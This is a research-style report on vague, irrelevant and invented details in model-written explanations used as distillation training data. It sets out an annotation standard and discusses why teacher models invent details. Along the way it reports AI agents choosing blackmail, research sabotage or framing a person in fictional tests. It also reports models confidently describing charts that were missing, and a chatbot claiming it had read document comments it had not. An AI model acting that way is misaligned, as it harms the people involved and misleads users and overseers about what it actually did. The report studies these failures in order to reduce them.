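# Vague and Invented Details in Language-Model Explanations Used as Training Data

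## How model-written explanations become training data

Language models can explain their answers, and developers often use these explanations as training data. One model, the teacher, writes an explanation for each of several thousand cases. A second model, the student, then learns to reproduce those explanations from the same inputs. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run, but it can be a copy of the teacher. Some developers do this because a small model answers better after learning from written reasons. Others want the explanations themselves, so that a person can see why a model rated a summary poorly or advised against a plan.

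The teacher's explanations, which the student learns to copy, can be vague or contain irrelevant or invented details. A vague explanation would fit many cases or answers equally well, so it does not explain this one. An irrelevant detail is a specific statement, true or false, that does not help explain the answer. An invented detail is a specific statement presented as fact that neither the evidence nor sound general knowledge supports.

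### A constructed example

The following case is constructed, and later sections return to it. A bike-share operator wants a small model that explains changes in daily use. It holds 10,000 daily records and asks a large model to explain the change in each one. In one record, trips fell 40% on a Tuesday and 31 of the system's 80 stations stayed closed. The record contains nothing else of note, and no weather data. The teacher might write any of these:

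| Type | Constructed explanation |
|---|---|
| Vague | "Trips fell 40% because of various external factors that affected demand." |
| Irrelevant detail | "Trips fell 40% because 31 of 80 stations were closed. Many bike-share systems let riders unlock a bike by phone." |
| Invented detail | "Trips fell 40% because of heavy rain. The city's weather report recorded 22 mm." |
| Sound | "31 of 80 stations, about 39% of the network, were closed, which probably accounts for much of the 40% fall. The record is silent on weather, so a contribution from rain remains possible." |

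The rainfall figure counts as invented because nothing in the record supports it, even if it did rain that Tuesday. The explanation with the figure is more specific than the vague one and may well read better.

### From question to training target

Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) describe a real pipeline in unusual detail in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*. They wanted an open model that could pass the multiple-choice engineering fundamentals test for US reactor operators, which has an 80% pass mark.

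1. **Input and known answer.** They took 3,578 questions from the regulator's public question banks, each with four options and the correct letter.
2. **Prompt to the teacher.** Google's Gemini 3 Flash received the question, the options, the correct answer and three passages from government engineering handbooks. The prompt told it to explain step by step why that option was right, using principles in the passages.
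3. **Explanation.** The teacher wrote its reasons and closed with a fixed sentence naming the correct letter.
4. **Selection.** There was almost none. One question dropped out because the call to the teacher failed, and the other 3,577 explanations all went forward.
5. **Training.** Each example paired the question and options with the explanation, and the student, a 31-billion-parameter model, learned to produce the second from the first.

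With handbook retrieval added at test time, the trained student passed 8 of 14 past papers. The untrained model passed none.

The student in this pipeline saw less than the teacher did. Supplied evidence is the text, data or images that the student will also have when it must explain. Teacher-only information is anything else the teacher saw or knows, which in this pipeline includes the correct answer and the handbook passages. Hwang and colleagues also trained a second version of the student with passages in its input, but they used a different search method from the one that picked the teacher's passages. They realised afterwards that an explanation might therefore contain facts missing from the student's passages. The mismatch was unintended, which suggests that such mismatches can easily occur.

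Other pipelines select more strictly, usually by checking the answer. In the standard recipe, as *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) sets it out, the teacher writes an explanation and its own answer, and the developer keeps the pair only if that answer matches the known one. The pipeline in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) allows the teacher up to four attempts per case, keeps the first with the right label and discards the case if all four fail. (Its teacher also reads a page of task guidance that the student never gets.)

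An earlier paper, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), states this filter's assumption that explanations leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. That seems reasonable for arithmetic, where a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. But the filter removes none of the four explanations for the constructed bike-share record, because they all arrive at a 40% fall.

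### The fine-tuning loss

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer chooses a text for each input and further trains an existing model to predict each token of that text. The chosen text is called the training target, and here it is the teacher's explanation.

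For an input $x$ and a target made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the student's loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's adjustable parameters. In words: go through the target token by token, take the probability that the student gave to the token that actually comes next, take its logarithm, add these up and flip the sign. A token to which the student gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms). A token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the total down.

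The loss formula contains the input, the target and the student's probabilities, but no term for whether the target is true or relevant. Suppose the training set includes the constructed target about 22 mm of rain. The input includes a fall in trips and a count of closed stations, but no rainfall figure. The loss still goes down as the student gives "22" a higher probability. A true sentence and a false one add the same amount to the loss if the student finds their tokens equally predictable.

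West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, work out what this objective aims at. If the targets are samples from the teacher, the average loss equals the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution over texts and the student's, which is lowest when the two match. A perfect student would therefore make the teacher's errors as often as the teacher does. Their remedy is to change the distribution that the student learns from:

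$$P_{\text{teacher}}(y) \propto P_{\text{loose}}(y) \cdot A(y)$$

Here $P_{\text{loose}}$ is the teacher as prompted, and $A(y)$ is 1 for an acceptable text and 0 for an unacceptable one. In practice $A$ is a critic, a classifier trained on human ratings to accept or reject generated text. The loss stays the same, so any preference for true text has to come from how the targets are chosen before training begins.

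When a student must produce both an answer and an explanation, the developer also has to decide how much each counts. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, noticed that the explanation loss swamps the answer loss, simply because it sums over many words. They used a weighted total,

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{explanation}}$$

and got the best answer accuracy on their validation data at $\alpha = 0.6$. Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model*, add the two losses without weights. Either way, the answer term compares the student with a known correct answer, while the explanation term compares it only with what somebody wrote.

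### The order of explaining and answering

A model can write an explanation before or after it answers. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself!*, call the first approach "reasoning" and the second "rationalization". In their reasoning setup, one model received a question and its answer choices, wrote an explanation, then passed it to a second model, which chose an answer. In their rationalization setup, the explaining model's prompt ended with the answer label and the word "because". They argue that an explanation written this way cannot count as reasoning toward the answer, although it may still help a reader.

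Camburu and colleagues tried putting the label before the explanation and after it, on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. With the label first, accuracy was 83.96%, and they judged 34.68% of a small sample of explanations for correctly labelled pairs to be correct. With the explanation first, accuracy fell to 81.59% and correct explanations rose to 49.8%, or 64.27% with a better architecture. The comparison is not clean because the researchers picked the label-first model for its label accuracy alone, and the explanation-first models for how well they predicted explanations.

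The developer can also give the teacher the correct answer in advance and ask for an explanation, as the reactor pipeline did. Zelikman and colleagues did this only for problems their model had first failed to solve unaided. They gave it the answer as a hint, collected the explanation, and deleted the hint from the training prompt, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint". Giving the teacher the answer provides the student with examples of hard problems that would otherwise be missing from the training data. It also makes the answer filter nearly useless, because a teacher that already has the answer will usually reach it.

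Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Student, Many Teachers*, object that a teacher model given the answer justifies it instead of deriving it, and may fabricate a path to a short final answer. The student then learns to do the same without having the answer. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this objection. It compared several ways of writing the training targets, and students did worse when the teacher explained a supplied answer every time. Supplying the answer only after a failed attempt, so that the teacher could correct itself, gave a mean accuracy of 52.49%, against 51.61% for unaided teacher reasoning. With a shorter limit on the student's reasoning, correction scored slightly lower than unaided reasoning (52.65% against 52.78%), so the gain from correction is hard to distinguish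 from noise.

In the constructed bike-share set, the teacher also has the outcome before it starts, because the record includes the 40% fall. The student will read the same record, so it will have the outcome too, but it will have no source for the rain.

### From crowdworkers to GPT-3

People wrote the first large collections of free-text explanations. Camburu and colleagues had 6,325 crowdworkers explain the labels in a set of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The workers saw the correct label before they wrote, so even these early explanations justified a supplied answer. Some were also vague. Some workers pasted both sentences into a stock frame such as "just because this, doesn't mean that", and the researchers had to send back 11% of the explanations for rewriting. A year later, Rajani and colleagues collected explanations for commonsense questions, and they deleted and replaced entries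 that merely said the answer was the only correct option.

By 2021 OpenAI's GPT-3 could write the explanations. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave it a question, the correct answer and a handful of carefully written examples. Raters preferred GPT-3's explanations 78.9% of the time and those of Rajani's crowdworkers 7.2% of the time. The result was close to even (45.7% to 44.5%) against a better human-written set for the same kind of question. But the same raters found little new information in GPT-3's explanations, with a mean score of 0.1 against 0.6 for the better human set, so its text was fluent but close to what this report calls vague.

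Model-written text was also cheaper. West and colleagues generated 6.5 million short statements of everyday cause and effect with GPT-3 for roughly $6,000. They estimated the cost of a human-written collection a tenth the size at about $40,000. Two years later, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, trained small T5 models on explanations from Google's much larger PaLM. On one language inference benchmark, a T5 model one forty-fifth the size of PaLM outperformed it.

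### Current uses

Some researchers use model-written explanations to train judge models, which are language models that assess another model's text. In the Apple paper *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026) had a large teacher model comment on each summary's accuracy, coherence and coverage. They trained one small student model to write such comments and another to predict the human rating from them. They then trained the comment-writing model further with reinforcement learning. Its reward was the log-probability that the rating model assigned to the actual human rating, given the comment.

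On a safety-rating task, a model trained only to imitate the teacher reached a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, slightly below the 0.67 of a model that used no explanations. The second stage, reinforcement learning, raised the correlation to 0.71. Its reward measures whether a comment helps predict a rating, which is closer to usefulness than what the imitation loss measures, but it doesn't measure whether the comment is true.

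Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses explanations to change how a model behaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional tests in which an AI agent has a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with extra instructions in the prompt, which led the model to discuss its ethics and values openly, and removed those instructions before training. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%. The instructions were deliberately withheld from the model being trained, which makes them teacher-only information, and in this case they improved the training targets.

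The same team's best dataset consisted of advice to users facing an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted a reply, then rewrote it with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) in view. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times larger. Without the rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for general readers, concludes that demonstrating good behaviour is often not enough without giving the reasons for it. These experiments measured behaviour but did not check whether each explanation was accurate or specific.

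Kutasov and colleagues did worry about accuracy elsewhere in the project. When they wanted to teach Claude facts about its constitution, ordinary documents worked better than question-and-answer chats on tests of recall and hallucination. They hypothesize that a chat can teach both that the information is true and that the assistant habitually makes up information when someone asks about the topic. Their prompt for writing the documents still told Claude, in capital letters, not to fabricate.

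## Setting a standard for vague, irrelevant and invented details

An operator with 10,000 bike-share explanations needs a standard for deciding which ones are faulty, and two people who apply it should usually agree. The standard below splits this judgement into narrow questions. Asking only whether each explanation is acceptable would be simpler, but the answers barely reflect whether it says anything new. Wiegreffe and colleagues had raters score explanations on several qualities and also give an overall verdict. The verdict had a rank correlation of 0.31 with grammar and only 0.05 with whether the explanation contained anything new.

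### Five questions, in order

An annotator first splits the explanation into atomic claims, the smallest statements that a person can check separately. The annotator sees the student's input and the known answer, but not the teacher's prompt. The first four questions apply to each claim, and the last applies to the whole explanation.

1. **Is the claim specific?** A claim is specific if some finding could show it to be wrong. "31 of 80 stations stayed closed" is specific. "Various factors played a part" is not, so there is nothing to check and the annotator skips to the last question.
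2. **Does the supplied evidence state or entail it?** If so, the claim is supported. If the evidence contradicts it, the claim counts as invented.
3. **If the evidence is silent, is the claim safe general knowledge?** A well-informed reader should accept it without knowing anything about this record. "Rain discourages cycling" passes, but "it rained that Tuesday" does not. A specific claim that fails here is invented.
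4. **Would removing it weaken the explanation?** The annotator deletes the claim and rereads. If the reason for the answer is just as clear and well supported as before, the claim is irrelevant. Invented claims get this question too, because a claim can be both.
5. **Would the explanation fit a different answer equally well?** The annotator moves it to a record with another outcome and changes only the figure and direction. If it reads just as well there, it is vague.

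The annotator judges vagueness on the text as written, so a made-up detail such as 22 mm of rain can make an explanation specific enough to avoid the "vague" label, but the explanation is then labeled "invented". This is a good reason to record the labels separately.

Language models will write an explanation for almost any answer, so a fluent explanation for the right one proves little. In *EVADE* (2025), models wrote explanations for sentence pairs where the label could be "implies", "contradicts" or "neither". They tended to explain every label, which the paper describes as unlike the realistic range of human opinion.

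*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) has a similar questionnaire for the steps in a model's reasoning. Its first question is about relevance, followed by questions about the type of step, its logic and its support in evidence. In this report, relevance comes later because the student model trains on irrelevant inventions as well as relevant ones, and an annotator who stopped at "irrelevant" would undercount the inventions.

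### What counts as support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) suggests testing whether a source supports a claim by putting "according to" and the source in front of the claim, then asking whether an ordinary listener would agree. "According to the record, 31 of 80 stations stayed closed" passes this test, but "According to the record, it rained heavily" fails because the record doesn't mention rain.

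Some of their own examples are harder. In one, a source gives the running times of three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The listener has to add the numbers and know that these three films make up the trilogy.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give such cases a category of their own. Write $D$ for the source document, $E$ for outside knowledge, $s$ for a sentence and $\vDash$ for "logically implies". Leaving aside ambiguous sentences and those without factual content, their categories are:

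- supported: $D \vDash s$
- contradicting: $D \vDash \neg s$
- out-dependent: $D \nvDash s$, but $D \cup E \vDash s$
- fabricated: $D \nvDash \neg s$ and $D \cup E \nvDash s$

Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries, some of them by GPT-5. About 74% were supported, 12% were fabricated and 9% were out-dependent, meaning that checking them requires outside knowledge. For example, one article mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket in 1963, and the model's summary says he won the Masters Tournament, which only a reader who knows golf can check. The rule on outside knowledge therefore determines how roughly one sentence in eleven is judged.

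Their rule is too generous for training data because it allows sources the student cannot consult. Annotators could search the web and count any reliable page as outside knowledge, so if a weather site confirmed the 22 mm, they would label the rain claim out-dependent rather than fabricated.

Besides the supplied evidence, $S$, annotators may use only general knowledge, $G$, meaning facts that hold regardless of what happened in the case at hand. A specific claim $c$ is invented if it does not follow from the two together ($S \cup G \nvDash c$). If a claim contains "probably", the annotator checks only whether $S$ and $G$ make the rest of it likely.

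### Unsupported, false and unfaithful

People often use "hallucination" for unsupported claims, false claims and unfaithful explanations, but these can occur separately. An unsupported claim has no backing in the evidence, a false claim is contrary to fact, and an unfaithful explanation does not give the model's actual reason for its answer.

When Thomson and Reiter (2020) evaluated computer-written basketball reports in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, they had to choose whether to check statements against the system's input data or against the facts, and they chose the facts. One example report includes the claim that the Phoenix Suns will next play away to the Boston Celtics, although the system had no fixture data. Thomson and Reiter would not count this as an error if the fixture was correct. They argue that readers want true reports, and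 that annotators who know the sport can check truth more easily than they can search a system's inputs.

That seems reasonable for a published report, but support from the data matters more in a training target. A student model that learns to name a team's next opponent from data that doesn't list fixtures will be guessing every time, even if the teacher model happened to guess correctly.

An explanation can also be true and well supported and still be unfaithful. Suppose a judge model marks a summary down because it is short, then writes that the summary omits a key date. The date really is missing, so an annotator finds nothing wrong, yet the comment hides the reason for the low mark. Comparing the explanation with the input cannot reveal this, and the standard leaves it out. Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023), in *Digital Socrates*, do likewise: they judge the written explanation and make no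 claims about how models reason internally. (Ding and colleagues use "faithful" in another sense, to mean true to the source document. Here that property is called support.)

### Brief and vague

An explanation's length is poor evidence of whether it is vague. "31 of 80 stations stayed closed" explains the constructed record in six words. A teacher could also write that "demand for shared bikes reflects a complex interplay of operational, seasonal and behavioural factors, which on this day combined to reduce trips", which is much longer but would suit any bad day in the set.

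Wiegreffe and colleagues asked separately whether an explanation had the right amount of information and whether it supported the label. Under this report's standard, a short explanation that fits only the outcome it explains is not vague, even if a reader would have liked more detail.

### Hard cases

The following bike-share examples are constructed. Suppose the operator tells the teacher in the prompt that a burst water main closed 31 stations, but the daily record omits the cause. The teacher's sentence about the water main is then true and not made up. It still counts as invented because the record the student reads doesn't mention the water main, but the remedy is different. The operator can add the cause to the student's input and keep the sentence. By contrast, an engineering principle from the reactor pipeline's handbook passages would be acceptable as general knowledge.

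A guess is acceptable if the text marks it as a guess. "Rain may have contributed" passes because it states only a possibility, and rain does discourage cycling. "About 22 mm of rain may have contributed" fails because it hedges the rain's effect but states the measurement as fact. Ding and colleagues' prompt for judge models similarly allows a summary to be less certain than its source, but never more certain. An explanation made up of guesses like "Weather may have contributed" is still vague, because such guesses fit every record.

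Hypothetical illustrations are acceptable on the same condition. "If the nearest station is closed, a rider may take the bus" shows how closures reduce trips and makes no claim about that Tuesday. "One commuter found her station closed and took the bus" is unacceptable unless the text makes clear that she is imaginary. The "if" has to appear in the target itself, because the student trains on the teacher's words without access to the intent behind them.

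Plausible inferences are harder to judge. Thomson and Reiter describe data that record a home game for the Memphis Grizzlies but not its location. The game was almost certainly in Memphis, although teams occasionally play a home game elsewhere. An annotator who checks only the data would always mark "in Memphis" as an error, while one who checks where the game was played would mark it only if the game was elsewhere. Under the standard set here, "probably in Memphis" passes. Stating "in Memphis" as fact narrowly fails, but an annotator who accepted it would do little harm.

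The standard should not ban all inference. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs a model not to infer, assume or generalise beyond the facts it receives. That rule suits the paper's task of turning a few facts into a sentence. But the bike-share record does not state a cause, so the same rule would forbid any explanation of the record.

However, models do overreach when they infer. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) used four language models to reword citizens' contributions to public consultations, then examined 100 outputs that annotators had to edit. Added analysis or conclusions made up 72% of the errors, even though the prompt told the models to add nothing.

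A rounded number is acceptable if it is rounded correctly. Thirty-one of 80 stations is 38.75%, so "about 39%" is supported and "almost half" is not. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) included such a rule in their guidelines for weather texts, where either 10.71°C or 11°C is acceptable. The language models they tested as annotators still marked some rounded values as misleading.

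### The forecast that mentioned hail

González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, report a case in which an expert accepted an unsupported detail. They trained a model to write Spanish forecasts from weather tables for Galicia, in north-western Spain, with entries for 32 zones at three times of day. One table contained showers but no hail. The model's forecast, in translation, described showers that were "occasionally stormy and accompanied by hail". The forecast a human meteorologist had written for the same table mentioned showers but no hail.

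The researchers asked a meteorologist to rate the error, and he found it acceptable because rain across the whole region brings a chance of hail in some places.

That reasoning supports "with a chance of hail", which would pass as a marked guess based on general knowledge. It does not support stating hail as part of the forecast, so an annotator should label the detail invented. This label is arguable because "occasionally" may cover the hail as well as the storms. But hail was one of the 20 values available for these tables, so its absence is some evidence against it.

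The meteorologist was judging whether the forecast would mislead a reader, and he may well be right about that. But a developer choosing training targets has to consider what the student model will learn to write when given a similar table.

Across 272 generated forecasts, an automatic check flagged 46 hallucinations, and the meteorologist accepted 12 of them. In four of those 12, the human-written forecast also mentioned weather absent from the table. In one case, both forecasts mentioned a storm with hail where the table had only a storm. The forecasters probably knew things that were not in the tables, and the model may have learned to add such details without having that information. González-Corbelle and colleagues suggest running their detector over the training texts to find and fix these cases.

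### How published error schemes differ

Published schemes categorize faults differently, so their percentages are rarely comparable. For text generated from structured data, Kasner and colleagues use six categories: contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive and other. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) uses four and puts irrelevant and repetitive text under "other". Neither scheme has a category for vagueness.

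The rating scale in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) was made for explanations, but it uses a single "non-redundancy" score for content that is irrelevant, repeated or not in the input. A developer who saw a low score could not tell whether the explanation had unnecessary sentences to cut or added details that were a reason to stop trusting the teacher model.

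Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024), in *SummExecEdit*, counted the faults in explanations. They used summaries with a planted factual error, and asked 22 language models to find the error and explain it. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the best of them, Claude 3 Opus, had a joint score of 0.49 out of 1 for detection and explanation. Two of the researchers graded about 1,200 explanations by hand, and the team sorted 350 incorrect or partly correct ones by fault:

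| Fault | Share of the 350 |
|---|---|
| Blamed an unrelated part of the summary or document | 45.4% |
| Explained the error correctly, then added unrelated explanation | 28.9% |
| Dwelt on what the summary left out instead of what it got wrong | 15.4% |
| Vague | 10.3% |

These are shares of faulty explanations, not of all explanations. Thorat and colleagues counted only the first fault they found in each, so an explanation that blamed the wrong sentence and then added unrelated material appears once, probably under wrong blame. At least 28.9% of the 350 therefore contained unrelated material.

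Their "vague" category covers explanations that are hard to follow or incomplete. An annotator using this section's standard would call some of these badly written and others just brief, so the 10.3% figure doesn't estimate vagueness as defined here. The scheme also has no category for invention. Wrong blame is the closest, since an explanation that blames a sound passage usually has to describe an error that isn't there.

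In *Digital Socrates*, Gu and colleagues classify the main flaw in an explanation along eight dimensions. They applied these to explanations from the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from Meta's 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science and common sense.

| Dimension | Flaw in the explanation | Nearest label here |
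|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Misreads the question or the options | None |
| Lack justification | States the answer without an informative reason | Vague |
| Incorrect information | States false facts | Invented |
| Missing information | Omits a crucial fact or perspective | None |
| Incorrect reasoning | Makes a wrong leap | None |
| Incomplete reasoning | Stops before it reaches the answer | Sometimes vague |
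| Inconsistent answer | Reaches a conclusion that does not match the answer | None |
| Irrelevant | Uses irrelevant or redundant material | Irrelevant |

Several of these flaws are serious but fall outside the standard, which covers only three kinds of fault. An explanation with correct facts but a faulty inference would pass. Conversely, *Digital Socrates* has no dimension for a claim that is unsupported but possibly true. Its questions came without a source document, so annotators could check only whether a claim was true, and they would not have objected to a rainfall figure that happened to be right.

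Even when the models answered correctly, 13% of their explanations had a significant flaw, and a filter that checks only answers would have kept all of these flawed explanations. Every model in these two studies dates from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are probably more outdated than the categories.

### The bike-share explanations, labelled

Under the standard, the four constructed explanations from the start of the bike-share case come out as follows.

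| Constructed explanation | Label | Likely disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Trips fell 40% because of various external factors that affected demand." | Vague | Whether the record also contradicts it, since closed stations are a problem of supply |
| "Trips fell 40% because 31 of 80 stations were closed. Many bike-share systems let riders unlock a bike by phone." | Second sentence irrelevant | Whether "because" is too strong for a cause that the record does not state |
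| "Trips fell 40% because of heavy rain. The city's weather report recorded 22 mm." | Both sentences invented | How many inventions to count: the rain, its effect, the report and the figure |
| "31 of 80 stations, about 39% of the network, were closed, which probably accounts for much of the 40% fall. The record is silent on weather, so a contribution from rain remains possible." | Sound | Whether the sentence about weather is irrelevant |

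The last disagreement is about the sentence on rain. The record also lacks information on strikes, roadworks and school holidays, so one annotator could fairly ask why the explanation mentions only rain. Another would reply that readers will wonder about the weather first, and that the sentence shows why the explanation uses the word "probably". If none of the 10,000 records has weather data, the same sentence would fit all of them, and it would be boilerplate if the teacher wrote it every time.

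Annotators agree better on hard facts than on judgements like these. Thomson and Reiter's three annotators reached a kappa of 0.79 on types of error in basketball reports, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most disagreements arose because one annotator had missed an error. Some annotators also marked one error where others marked two.

Other studies report lower agreement, though the measures differ. Seven members of Kasner and colleagues' team marked errors in the same 12 texts, and their average overlap score was 0.444 out of 1. Wiegreffe and colleagues' raters scored qualities such as new information and support for the label. Their alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.48 on commonsense questions and 0.31 on sentence pairs. *FaithBench* (2024), a set of labelled errors in model-written summaries, has a "benign" label for unsupported content that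 a reader would accept and a "questionable" label for unclear cases. Its annotators had low agreement on both.

The questions about general knowledge and removal will therefore probably cause the most trouble, and each explanation needs at least two annotators. The operator can settle the dispute over "because" with one written rule, for example that explanations must always use "probably" when giving a cause that isn't in the record. The question of what counts as safe general knowledge will come up again with every new kind of record.

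## Why teachers write vague or invented explanations

Teachers may invent details for several reasons that need different fixes, so an operator can't tell what to change just from labelling an explanation "invented". A teacher that gives a rainfall figure it wasn't supplied might be filling a gap in the record or helping to justify an outcome it already had. The prompt might also have asked for three paragraphs, or training might have rewarded confident guesses. Several of these causes can act together.

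An easy way to separate these causes is to change one element at a time. The operator has the teacher explain 50 records, labels the results, then makes one change and repeats the process. The sample is small, so only a large shift, say from 20 faulty explanations to 8, means much. All bike-share examples in the tests below are constructed.

### The evidence does not contain the reason

Some records don't include a reason for the outcome. If no stations had closed on that Tuesday, the record would contain a 40% fall in trips with no explanation. The right response would be "the record shows no cause". A teacher may instead write a vague explanation that fits any record, or invent a plausible cause.

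*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how invented details arise from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The paper proves that pretraining produces errors even when the documents contain none, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model can learn, unlike spelling. In a simplified setting, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

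The rainfall in one city on a particular Tuesday is the same kind of fact. A model trained on thousands of weather reports can write a convincing figure, but it has no way to get that figure right.

OpenAI tested how models respond when evidence is missing by deleting the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

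The 9% may make GPT-5 look better than it is, because the CharXiv test closely resembles part of the model's training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training in which developers removed important content from users' requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task.

Later models did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, divides the test by how strictly the prompt fixed the form of the answer:

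| Model | Strict output requirements | Lenient output requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI partly blames prompts such as "Only output an integer", which don't let the model report a missing image. Such prompts account for much of GPT-5.2's rate, but 54% is still well above GPT-5.1's figure under lenient prompts. These models are now a year old or more, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current teacher. But the rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 suggests that a developer should repeat the test whenever the teacher changes.

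Evidence can also go missing by accident. *GPT-5.2 Lies About Reading your Documents* (2025), a blog post from the University of Virginia, reports that ChatGPT, when asked whether it could read the comments in a Word file, said it could. The comments were about a cat and her favourite toys, but ChatGPT's response discussed dogs. This is a single anecdote, but a pipeline that drops a field from every record could cause the same failure across a whole dataset.

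An operator can test for this cause by deleting the reason from records where it is obvious, such as the station closures. A good teacher should then write that the record gives no reason, provided the prompt permits that answer. If the teacher keeps giving reasons as confidently as before, it will probably do the same for records that never contained one.

### The teacher already has the answer

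A teacher that is given the answer tends to justify it even when the evidence is weak. It can then write a vague explanation that restates the answer in other words, or invent the missing premise.

There is good evidence that teachers often restate the question or answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues' raters found little new information in GPT-3's explanations of answers it was given, and the SCOTT paper, which introduces a training method covered later, found that many GPT-3 rationales added none.

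The evidence that giving teachers the answer causes them to invent details is weaker. Ma and colleagues argued that it would, but Goncharov and colleagues measured students' accuracy, not whether the teacher's explanations contained made-up facts. The models in *EVADE* gave reasons for every label, which is more direct evidence, but more than one label can be defensible for the same pair of sentences, so those reasons may not have been invented. The mechanism is plausible, but an operator should test for it before redesigning a pipeline around it.

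The operator can test the teacher by reversing the outcome in the record, so that trips rose 40% while 31 stations stayed closed. In a sound explanation, the teacher would write that closures normally reduce trips, so the record does not account for the rise. If it credits sunshine or a street festival instead, it is justifying whatever outcome it receives.

If that happens, the operator can hide the trip count and ask the teacher to predict the direction of the change before explaining it. This loses some hard cases, but the remaining explanations at least start from the evidence.

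### Prompts and preference training that favour detail

A prompt can require more text than the evidence can support. GDELT Project's *Hallucinating Detail In Simple Summaries* gives an example. The project, which monitors world news, gave an older Google model, Bison-32K, a made-up 29-word television transcript. It contained one sentence about Donald Trump announcing another run for president and one about Joe Biden travelling to China to discuss Ukraine. The prompt required a title, a description and a summary of each story.

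The model turned 29 words into about 100. GDELT then varied the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token.

| Run | Material missing from the transcript |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 0.2 | The year 2024, Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate, the slogans "save America" and "make America great again", a meeting with Xi Jinping, talks on trade and climate |
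| Additions forbidden | The same, except that "save America" became "save our country" |
| Temperature 0 | The same, with only one slogan |
| Temperature 0.99 | Mar-a-Lago and one slogan again, plus talks on Taiwan, a White House quotation and a third story, "Winter Storm Hits East Coast" |
| No transcript, temperature 0.2 | Four complete stories, including the theft of 100 golf balls in Florida |

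The storm story, which included heavy snow, ice, wind and blizzard warnings, is a documented case of an invented weather report. However, it appeared in a summary and was not used as a reason for anything.

The GDELT Project concludes that giving a model its source text does not stop it from hallucinating, and these runs support that for this model. They don't show how much of the hallucination came from requiring three fields, because GDELT never ran a version that asked for only one sentence. Each story had only one sentence of source text, so after writing a title and a description, the model had nothing left to put in the summary. The instruction to add nothing conflicted with the instruction to fill every field, and the model followed the second.

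GPT-5.2's integer prompts caused the opposite problem by allowing too little text. Neither required format had a place to write "the source does not contain this".

The GDELT runs also show a weakness in a popular quick check, which is to generate the same text several times and distrust whatever changes. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that when a model lacks the knowledge to answer, its answers tend to be arbitrary and to contradict one another. For example, a chatbot gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts. The check would catch the changing slogan in GDELT's summaries but not Mar-a-Lago, which appeared in all four runs that had a transcript. Trump did announce his 2024 campaign there, so the model had probably learned the fact in training, but it would still count as invented in a training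 target.

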